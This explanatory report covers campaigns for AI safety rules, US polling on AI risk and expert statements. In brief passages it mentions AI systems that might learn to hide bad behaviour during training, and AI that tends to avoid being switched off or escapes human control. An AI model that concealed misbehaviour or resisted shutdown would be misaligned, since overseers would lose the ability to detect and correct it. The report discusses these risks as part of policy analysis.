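# Building public and political support for AI safety rules

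## What does it mean to build support for AI safety rules before a disaster?

Building support for AI safety rules means persuading the public, experts and officials to back legal limits on advanced AI before a serious accident pushes them to do so. Advocacy groups do most of this work, and some researchers and AI companies join in. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many also want to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task, because they think it might kill all humans. This danger is called extinction risk. The broader term "existential risk" also covers outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses the chance of a good future.

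Most of these campaigners want binding rules, which are legal duties backed by penalties or other enforcement. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise without legal force, so a company can drop it when keeping it becomes expensive.

### Proactive measures

A proactive measure is a safeguard that the rules require before the harm it guards against has happened. Testing before release is the standard example. The developer has to check whether a new model can, say, break into computer networks on its own or help a novice make a biological weapon and, if so, fix the model or hold it back. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a strategy that the London campaign group ControlAI launched in March 2025, contains a stricter version that would require companies to demonstrate, before running an AI at all, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

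Incident reporting, a milder measure, requires companies to tell a regulator when a system fails dangerously or nearly does. Small failures are useful mainly as warnings of large ones, even though a rule that waits for something to go wrong can look reactive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage hazardous technology, describes this approach in civil aviation, where the industry meticulously tracks non-fatal failures and shares the lessons, and fatal accidents have fallen for decades.

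### Why acting early is politically hard

AI safety rules adopted before a disaster immediately burden a few powerful firms, which must pay for tests, delay products and disclose embarrassing failures. The benefit of preventing a disaster is uncertain, comes later and is shared by everyone, so hardly anyone has a strong private reason to fight for the rules.

A standard scheme in political science, which The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) traces to James Q. Wilson, sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse. AI safety rules mostly have concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. Wilson called this combination "entrepreneurial" because somebody has to take the initiative and mobilise people who would otherwise stay quiet. Clean air is the classic case. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, explains that each citizen gains only a little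 from cleaner air while a small number of companies bear heavy costs, so interest-group politics underrepresents the citizens. The US Congress still passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970, which shows that this disadvantage can be overcome.

Voters may add to the problem. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election returns with disaster spending and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness before one. Politicians therefore have a reason to neglect preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on it prevents about $15 of later damage. A policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, disputes this pessimistic view of voters. It draws on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded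 that legislators underrate the public's interest in preparedness. Both views could be right, since voters might favour preparedness and still fail to reward it at the polls. Both also concern natural disasters, which are familiar to voters, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

Timing makes this worse. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but cannot tell which harms will matter. Later the harms are plain, but firms, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist changing it. Collingridge gave the example of the automobile. In 1908 a government could have changed its design or use without much trouble, but no one could have predicted the air pollution. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025)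 applies the dilemma to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technological change.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and the record since then supports him up to a point. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that advocates of control often lose the first round or two, then gain ground as the harm grows and remedies get cheaper. For example, countries allowed millions of polluting cars on the road before reducing their emissions. But the article counts late action as a success only where nature can recover and nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly. People who fear extinction from AI think it does not meet this condition, which is the core of their case for acting before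 a disaster. The article also lists "weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, a description that fits general-purpose AI fairly well.

Testing and incident reporting are particularly appealing before a disaster because they produce knowledge about harms while the technology is still fairly easy to change. A ban or a licensing system requires much more confidence about what will go wrong.

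### From awareness to enforcement

Advocates rely, more or less explicitly, on a sequence of seven steps from a member of the public who has never thought about AI risk to a regulator who fines a company.

| Link | What has to happen | Work that mainly aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People learn that the danger may exist | Mass campaigns |
| Concern | They find it credible and worry about it | Mass campaigns, expert statements |
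| Salience | It matters to them compared with other issues | Mass campaigns |
| Demand | They write, march or vote, so that inaction costs politicians something | Mass campaigns with organised members |
| Agenda | Ministers or committee chairs give it time | Briefings, expert statements |
| Law | A legislature passes a binding rule | Briefings, draft bills, company practice that lawmakers can copy |
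| Enforcement | A regulator checks compliance and punishes breaches | Advice to agencies, safety practice inside companies |

Several organisations try to influence AI safety rules. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, lobbies governments and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many leading scientists and company heads signed the same year. PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, holds protests and lobbies for an international halt to frontier AI development. ControlAI briefs lawmakers individually and asks them to support a ban on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute polls American voters about AI and shares the results with journalists and officials. AI companies,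 including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write their own safety policies and lobby over the laws that would bind them. Industry groups that oppose stricter rules, such as the political fund Leading the Future, spend money on elections to keep regulation light.

Campaigners disagree about the main obstacle. Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, calls awareness the necessary first step, arguing that most decision-makers have never heard the case for extinction risk and will not make real sacrifices for something they do not understand. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that most people already want AI to slow down, and that what is missing is urgency and a feeling of responsibility among politicians.

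Both views can find support in the same survey. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report that 78 percent of the 2,000 American adults they surveyed in March and April 2025 rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at 6 or more out of 10. But respondents did not rank monitoring against issues such as wages or health care, so someone could rate it 10 and still not consider it when voting.

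In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 fundraising appeal, da Rui and Fournes give the fullest account of why concern about AI doesn't lead to action. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing and more or less believes it, but does nothing because a fast-growing industry is pushing the other way and her constituents never write to her about AI. They argue that six months of letters might change this, but a better briefing would not. They report that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. One such remark is thin evidence, and asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline. Still, their explanation can be tested. If it is right, lawmakers who hear from voters should act more often than lawmakers who hear only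 from experts.

Demand for rules turns into law unevenly. Political scientists call a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide a "policy window". A window often opens after a focusing event, which is a sudden and visible harm or near miss. People who write about AI tend to call this a "warning shot". Da Rui and Fournes expect a pause in AI development to depend on such a moment, and argue that the organisation able to use it has to exist beforehand.

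Expert statements aim to build elite consensus, which is broad agreement among experts, company leaders and officials that a problem is real and needs action. A minister can respond to that consensus without waiting for voters. Company practice can also lead to rules without public pressure. If one developer tests its models and survives commercially, lawmakers can see that testing is feasible and require it by law. Company practice matters again once the law is in force, because a testing law achieves little in a firm without a safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that give safety the attention it warrants. Similarly, Sargent and colleagues point out that even a well-designed regime can meet resistance if the public distrusts the institution that runs it.

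### Early arguments for outreach and for insider work

For years the people most worried about AI worked largely out of sight. They took jobs in leading AI companies, government and think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes an early example. The American grantmaker gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and the grantmaker's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the work the money would fund.

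The blogger Scott Alexander defended friendly relations with AI companies in his 2022 essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He argued that a campaign to shame AI developers would do the most damage to the firms most responsive to shaming, at that time DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and let rivals who cared less take the lead. Safety researchers might also lose their funding and their access to the latest models. Hostility could turn ordinary AI researchers against them, much as Texas oilmen are against environmentalists.

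Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replied that her colleagues were applying a double standard. They had set out to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious to discuss. She pointed out that restraint is common. Countries have largely avoided human cloning, and American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She argued that if enough people came to condemn reckless AI development, their judgment would influence job choices, company policies and national laws. Her examples show that societies hold back valuable technologies, but also that caution can lead to deaths, as it surely did in the vaccine case. They are better evidence for restraint in general than for public campaigning. Biologists themselves, for instance,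 organised the moratorium on early genetic engineering.

A month later, Karnofsky made a careful case for outreach in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023). He worried that people would grasp "AI will be enormously powerful" more easily than "building it in haste could ruin everyone", and that a listener who absorbed only the first might conclude that his own country must build it before anyone else does. Karnofsky thought governments, and national security officials above all, were especially prone to this. So he discouraged slogans and asked communicators to help people understand the issue well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. He also feared that training might teach AI systems to hide bad behaviour, so that incidents would become rarer and public concern would fade while the danger grew. One message he did want to spread was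 that developers should have to establish safety before deployment. He sketched how that might become law, with leading companies committing first, newer ones following under soft pressure from employees and investors, and governments eventually writing the standard into regulations and treaties.

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from legislators to civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public position. In *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI criticizes the "inside game" of seeking influential posts as secretive and undemocratic, citing the OpenAI board seat as one example. It also argues that such posts are few, so allies end up competing for them, whereas a public campaign can always use another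 volunteer. As evidence for its approach, ControlAI cites its British pilot, in which more than 20 parliamentarians endorsed the campaign in under three months, over a third of those it had briefed. However, endorsing a campaign is much easier than voting against one's own government.

The most developed defence of quiet work came later, in Charbel-Raphaël's *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026). He co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and says 70 percent of its work is private memos and letters to individual policymakers. In France, he argues, two or three people in the executive branch matter more to AI policy than the whole parliament. He says an advocate who opens with a prepared warning can alienate such an official for good, while one who first helps with the official's current work may later be consulted on the issue the advocate cares about. He also thinks campaigners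 fixed on a moratorium neglect "cheap asks" that could pass, such as mandatory incident reporting.

Charbel-Raphaël concedes that insider work has limits. Insiders can lose access to a minister's office after an election, and they must keep to what officials already find respectable. A commenter on his post who works in the French system added that when an organisation advises badly in private, nobody outside can notice and correct it, and the bad advice may end everyone else's access too. Credit is also hard to assign. Charbel-Raphaël credits insiders with achievements including the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, but he partly accepts a colleague's suggestion that outside pressure gave those insiders their access.

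## What does the public think about AI risk, and how firmly?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most want the government to regulate it more. Universities, news organisations and advocacy groups have all polled on this and got similar answers. Their polls are much less reliable on how many people expect a catastrophe, how much AI matters to voters compared with the cost of living, and which rules people would still support if those rules made them worse off.

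Headlines about polls often fail to distinguish between holding a view, caring about it and supporting a specific rule. For instance, someone may care a great deal about AI but dislike every proposed rule.

### Beliefs about the danger

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8 percent said too slowly, and roughly a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share saying "too fast" in February, 63 percent. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16 percent did, while only 19 percent said the pace was about right. Without that option, the people who chose it would apparently have said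 "about right", and hardly any would have said "too fast".

Fears of losing control of AI are nearly as common and have been stable. According to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62 percent of registered voters told Ipsos in the six days to October 5, 2026 that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The comparison is rough because the wording and the population differ a little, but three years of rapid progress and alarming news seem to have changed few minds on this question.

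Americans already had a more general unease about AI in 2018. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), found that 82 percent of the 2,000 Americans they surveyed that June thought AI and robots needed careful management. More respondents supported developing AI than opposed it, 41 percent to 22 percent.

General opinion of the technology has been less steady. Napolitan News Service (2026) found that in March 2026, 39 percent of voters thought programs like ChatGPT were good for America and 39 percent thought they were bad. The split had been 35 percent good to 34 percent bad in June 2023 and 48 to 28 in July 2025, so the recent fall mostly reverses an earlier rise.

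Polls on whether AI threatens humanity's survival have produced headline figures from 33 to 73 percent. In October 2026, 33 percent of adults saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Politico poll described in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 63 percent saw at least a "moderate risk".

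The polls differ much less if one counts only the strongest answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent were "very concerned". In the Politico poll, 20 percent saw a "significant risk" and another 17 percent thought extinction "almost certain", for a total of 37 percent. Somewhat more than a third of Americans therefore say they take the danger very seriously, and another quarter to a third are uneasy about it. Some of these answers probably express dislike of AI more than a forecast, since it is hard to believe that one American in six thinks extinction is almost certain and carries on as before.

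People also rate other dangers higher than extinction. In the ABC News poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs and 54 percent of it increasing inequality. Extinction ranked last among the risks in the poll. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Campaigners might therefore persuade more people by leading with an argument other than extinction, but only message tests can show whether they would.

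Americans are less optimistic about AI than people in much of Asia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 percent of respondents in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States, 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in countries such as Indonesia and Thailand are more urban and educated than the population, which may exaggerate the contrast. People who expect AI to do more good than harm may still want strict rules for it.

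### How much people care

A May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters found that 77 percent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Fox News, 2026). AP reports that about eight in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents did not have to weigh AI against other issues, as with Sargent and colleagues' monitoring question, so neither result measures salience.

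AI ranks below other issues when pollsters ask about priorities. Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but they still rank it below inflation and the economy. Exit polls are an even better test of priorities because respondents have just had to decide what their vote was about.

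Strong feelings about AI are mostly hostile. ABC News reports that 17 percent of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good. Politicians can therefore expect most letters about AI to be angry. But the 17 percent is a much smaller group than the 57 percent who called AI bad for society to any degree, and it probably includes many people whose main grievance is about jobs or a local data centre.

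Many opinions also rest on limited knowledge. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent said in August that they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. The researchers also asked people to judge 12 statements about AI and found a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew. This means many people have not yet heard the best arguments against a rule they say they support, though they may still be right to support it.

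### Support for a rule depends on the alternative

Support for more AI regulation is broad. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 66 percent wanted more, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 percent said it had done too much. But "more regulation" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban, so these answers don't show which bills people would support.

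The most detailed evidence on particular rules comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements on some questions, but on most policy questions they had to choose between two policies.

The agree/disagree questions produced the largest majorities. About 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. The second statement combines a claim with a policy. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, and few people have a reason to oppose an off switch when nobody mentions its drawbacks.

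Support fell when respondents had to choose between policies, but not below half. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22. The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection. However, the main "no regulation" option was fairly easy to reject, because it made users responsible for any illegal activity, while the standards option promised guardrails against bioweapons and AI escaping human control.

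Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The institute described a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully cite the result that suits them. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centres also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative was a data centre with AI guardrails.

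In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Only 21 percent chose the temporary ban over standards, though it is a similar policy. Part of the gap exists because the two policies start at different levels of capability. But many respondents evidently agree with the principle behind a ban and still prefer standards when given the choice. This is awkward for groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI, which want a prohibition or a halt, and encouraging for supporters of mandatory testing.

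Other pollsters have asked whether people would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Thirty percent of its respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid advancement aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. But people can want AI development to slow down and also want it to outpace China's, until a law makes them choose. In a September 2026 poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans held both views.

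All these questions also place the burden on companies or the country as a whole. None of them measures whether people would pay more for a service, give up a tool they use at work or wait longer for a new medicine. Medicine may be the hardest test, since 57 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to help medical research, by far their most hopeful answer. These polls can't show whether support for safety rules would survive an opposing campaign about delayed cures.

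Voters are less sure who should make the rules. Half of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, and a further 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI, which is the strongest form of federal preemption (national law overriding state law). Annenberg found that 52 percent favour the federal government taking the lead. These results are compatible, because people can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to block state rules in the meantime. Fox News found registered voters split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries.

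### Margins of error, panels and funders

Advocacy groups paid for some of the best-known AI polls. The AI Policy Institute, which wants policymakers to take AI risk seriously, designs its own questionnaires. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). News organisations and universities, which have less at stake, also find clear majorities for regulation, so advocacy funding cannot explain the basic result.

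A funder can still influence which questions get asked and which answers get emphasized. One of the AI Policy Institute's chart headings states that every oversight measure it tested had more than 65 percent support among Republicans, but its figures show 61 percent support for government-led safety standards and 49 percent for coordination with allies. In 2023 the institute had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. That supports the institute's choice of panel, but YouGov used identical wording, so any slant in the questions would have affected both polls.

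The way a pollster finds respondents matters too. The October survey by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) used a panel that Ipsos recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Ipsos gives an internet connection and a device to households that lack them (Pew Research Center, *Ipsos KnowledgePanel and Omnibus methodology*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer. Volunteers may differ from other people in ways that nobody measured, and a larger sample does not fix that. Narrative Strategies (2026), which polled voters with a similar kind of sample, notes that a traditional margin of error does not strictly apply to such samples.

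The table compares each reported margin with the margin for a simple random sample of the same size, both in percentage points.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Simple random margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, from Labow | Sept 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, random panel | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Oct 9–13, 2026 | 2,545 adults, random panel | 1.9 | 2 |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, drawn from a voter file | 3.1 | 3 |
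| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb 17–Mar 20, 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens, random panel | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in panels | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Future of Life Institute | Sept 29–Oct 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults, text message and panel | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Weighting explains most of the differences between the last two columns. If a sample contains too few young men, the pollster counts each young man's answers more heavily. This corrects the balance but makes the result depend more on a few people, so the sample carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. The Future of Life Institute's margin matches the simple formula exactly, which suggests that the calculation left out weighting. A reported margin may therefore be small only because the pollster didn't account for weighting when calculating it.

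The AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 people reported a margin of error of 4.2 points, which is larger than its sample size alone would imply. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the margin for a simple random sample of n people is at most 0.98 divided by the square root of n, or about 3.1 points for 1,007 people. A margin of 4.2 points means the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people, since (0.98 ÷ 0.042)² is about 545. Weighting therefore shrank the effective sample by a factor of about 1.85 (1,007 ÷ 545), known as the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for its own survey, so this loss of precision is not limited to opt-in polls.

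Estimates for subgroups are the least precise. The institute surveyed about 339 Republicans. If weighting reduced precision as much for them as for everyone else, their results are only as precise as those from a simple random sample of about 183 people, and a figure near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points. A comparison between parties includes the uncertainty in both estimates. On the off switch, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed. If the survey included a similar number of Democrats, the margin on that 5-point gap is also about 7 points, so the true gap could be as large as 12 points, or Republicans could be slightly more supportive than Democrats. The institute calls partisan differences on such items "negligible", but its sample is too small to establish that. The sample is large enough to show that large majorities in both parties are in favour,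 because even the Republican figure of 83 percent is far above half.

The widest party gap in the survey, 11 points on export controls, only just exceeds its margin of error of about 10 points. With fifteen comparisons, a gap that large could easily arise by chance. But the 32-point gap in concern between the youngest and oldest voters is far too big for sampling error to explain, even if each age group had only 200 respondents.

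### Party, age and experience with AI

Other polls find clear party differences, though majorities of both parties are usually on the same side. AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI development was too fast. In Annenberg's survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap on questions like Annenberg's is probably wider because respondents are judging a government that President Trump leads, but AP-NORC found a similar gap with a question that did not mention the government. In the ABC News poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

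Partisan views of AI can also change quickly. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the shares were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, while the overall figure barely moved. The White House passed from Democratic to Republican control between the two surveys, and voters may have been responding to that. The parties stayed close on strict regulation, with 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans in support, so the reversal has not yet extended to views on policy.

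Polls give conflicting results on whether older or younger people worry more about AI. In the Fox News poll, 69 percent of voters under 30 thought regulating AI was urgent, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60, and ABC News found that 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and over. Gallup (2026) also reports that young adults' opinions of AI have worsened faster than older adults' opinions.

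The surveys that found older people more worried sampled registered or likely voters, while those that found young people more worried sampled all adults. Young people who vote may be less worried about AI than young people who don't. The surveys also used different questions, and a person can think AI is bad for society without trusting Congress to fix it. Until pollsters ask voters and all adults the same questions in one survey, the claim that either the young or the old are more worried is too uncertain to build a campaign on.

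The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that people who use AI regularly are less negative about it, though not about data centres. The survey does not establish whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already like it use it more. But even AI's heaviest users and biggest fans want more regulation, according to Navigator Research. In Annenberg's earlier survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still said the government had done too little.

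### Little trust in either party

In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 49 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a better job on AI, while 26 percent chose the Democrats and 19 percent the Republicans. That was the highest "neither" share among 13 issues, ahead of corruption at 41 percent. AP-NORC's figure for neither party was 39 percent. Fox News (2026) reported in April that 51 percent of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent the Republicans, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The wording of the question also affects these results, since pressing people to choose a party can make a weak preference look firm.

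Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in company leaders, which helps explain why voluntary commitments don't satisfy the public. Voters also doubt the government. In a poll from early 2026, described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate it.

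AP also reports that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Because so few voters are attached to a party's position, either party could probably still win credit by taking up AI safety. But the Rutgers results suggest that if only one party takes up the issue, the other's supporters may turn against it.

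## How far do experts, company leaders and officials agree about the danger?

Most AI researchers, the heads of several leading AI companies and a growing share of officials accept that advanced AI could do serious harm and that somebody should work to prevent it. They agree much less about how likely a catastrophe is, and least about what the law should require.

The public trusts independent experts most to regulate AI, so campaigners have worked hard to show that experts are worried. They mostly do this by collecting signatures and showing the names to lawmakers in briefings.

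### Open letters and statements

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial. More than 150 people initially signed it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who circulated the letter, wanted common ground between people who feared for humanity's survival and people who thought the press was unfair to AI. He found it, partly because signing didn't require anyone to give anything up. The signatories did not ask governments for rules, and governments made none in response. Musk donated $10 million for research grants that month.

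In March 2023 the institute made a much more demanding request, asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk again, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. No company paused, and a year later the institute pointed out that companies had invested vast sums in training even larger systems. By then Musk had started his own AI company. Some journalists did credit the letter with making governments treat AI as urgent.

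David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, suggested a single sentence instead of a letter, so that people who disagreed about most other things could still sign. The Center for AI Safety published the statement on May 30, 2023. In 22 words, the signatories declared that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, more than 100 AI professors, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

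Neither OpenAI's Sam Altman nor Bill Gates had signed the pause letter. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where to pause, and Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Two months later both signed the one-sentence statement, which set a goal but required no one to act, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a bigger training run. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement, wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully, and hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November. No binding rule came directly from the statement. It probably helped draw governments' attention to AI, although ChatGPT had already made the technology hard for them to ignore.

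In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute again made a specific demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 sentence, did not. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, but Congress has not passed it.

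Anyone drafting a public statement on AI risk has to choose between wide support and specific demands. A short, general statement can make a fear respectable, because a minister who repeats it is siding with Nobel laureates and company heads, but it gives legislators nothing to write into a bill. A specific demand does give them something and also reveals who will resist, though opponents can then point to the eminent people who declined to sign. Campaigners probably need both, but in 2023 they came in an unlucky order, because the pause letter went out before the broad statement had shown how many experts shared the underlying worry.

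The International AI Safety Report presents expert opinion more carefully. Governments commissioned it at Sunak's summit, and about 100 experts led by Bengio produced the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 30 countries nominated advisers. The experts review evidence and recommend no particular policy, so governments could support the project without committing themselves to anything. The report is the most official statement of expert consensus, but its first edition records disagreement about whether humans might lose control of AI. Some experts find this implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

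### Surveys of researchers

Lists of signatories can't show how typical the signatories' views are. The largest attempt to measure researchers' views is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace leads. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal responded to its survey, about 15 percent of those it contacted. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet about two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

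The precise numbers deserve little weight. AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 percent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans failed to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Most researchers evidently don't have a settled probability in mind. Still, their answers show that a large share of the field thinks the danger is too big to dismiss, unless worried researchers were much more willing to take part in the survey.

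For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements.

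Respondents who knew less about AI safety research also tended to worry less. The survey included the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Respondents who were more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

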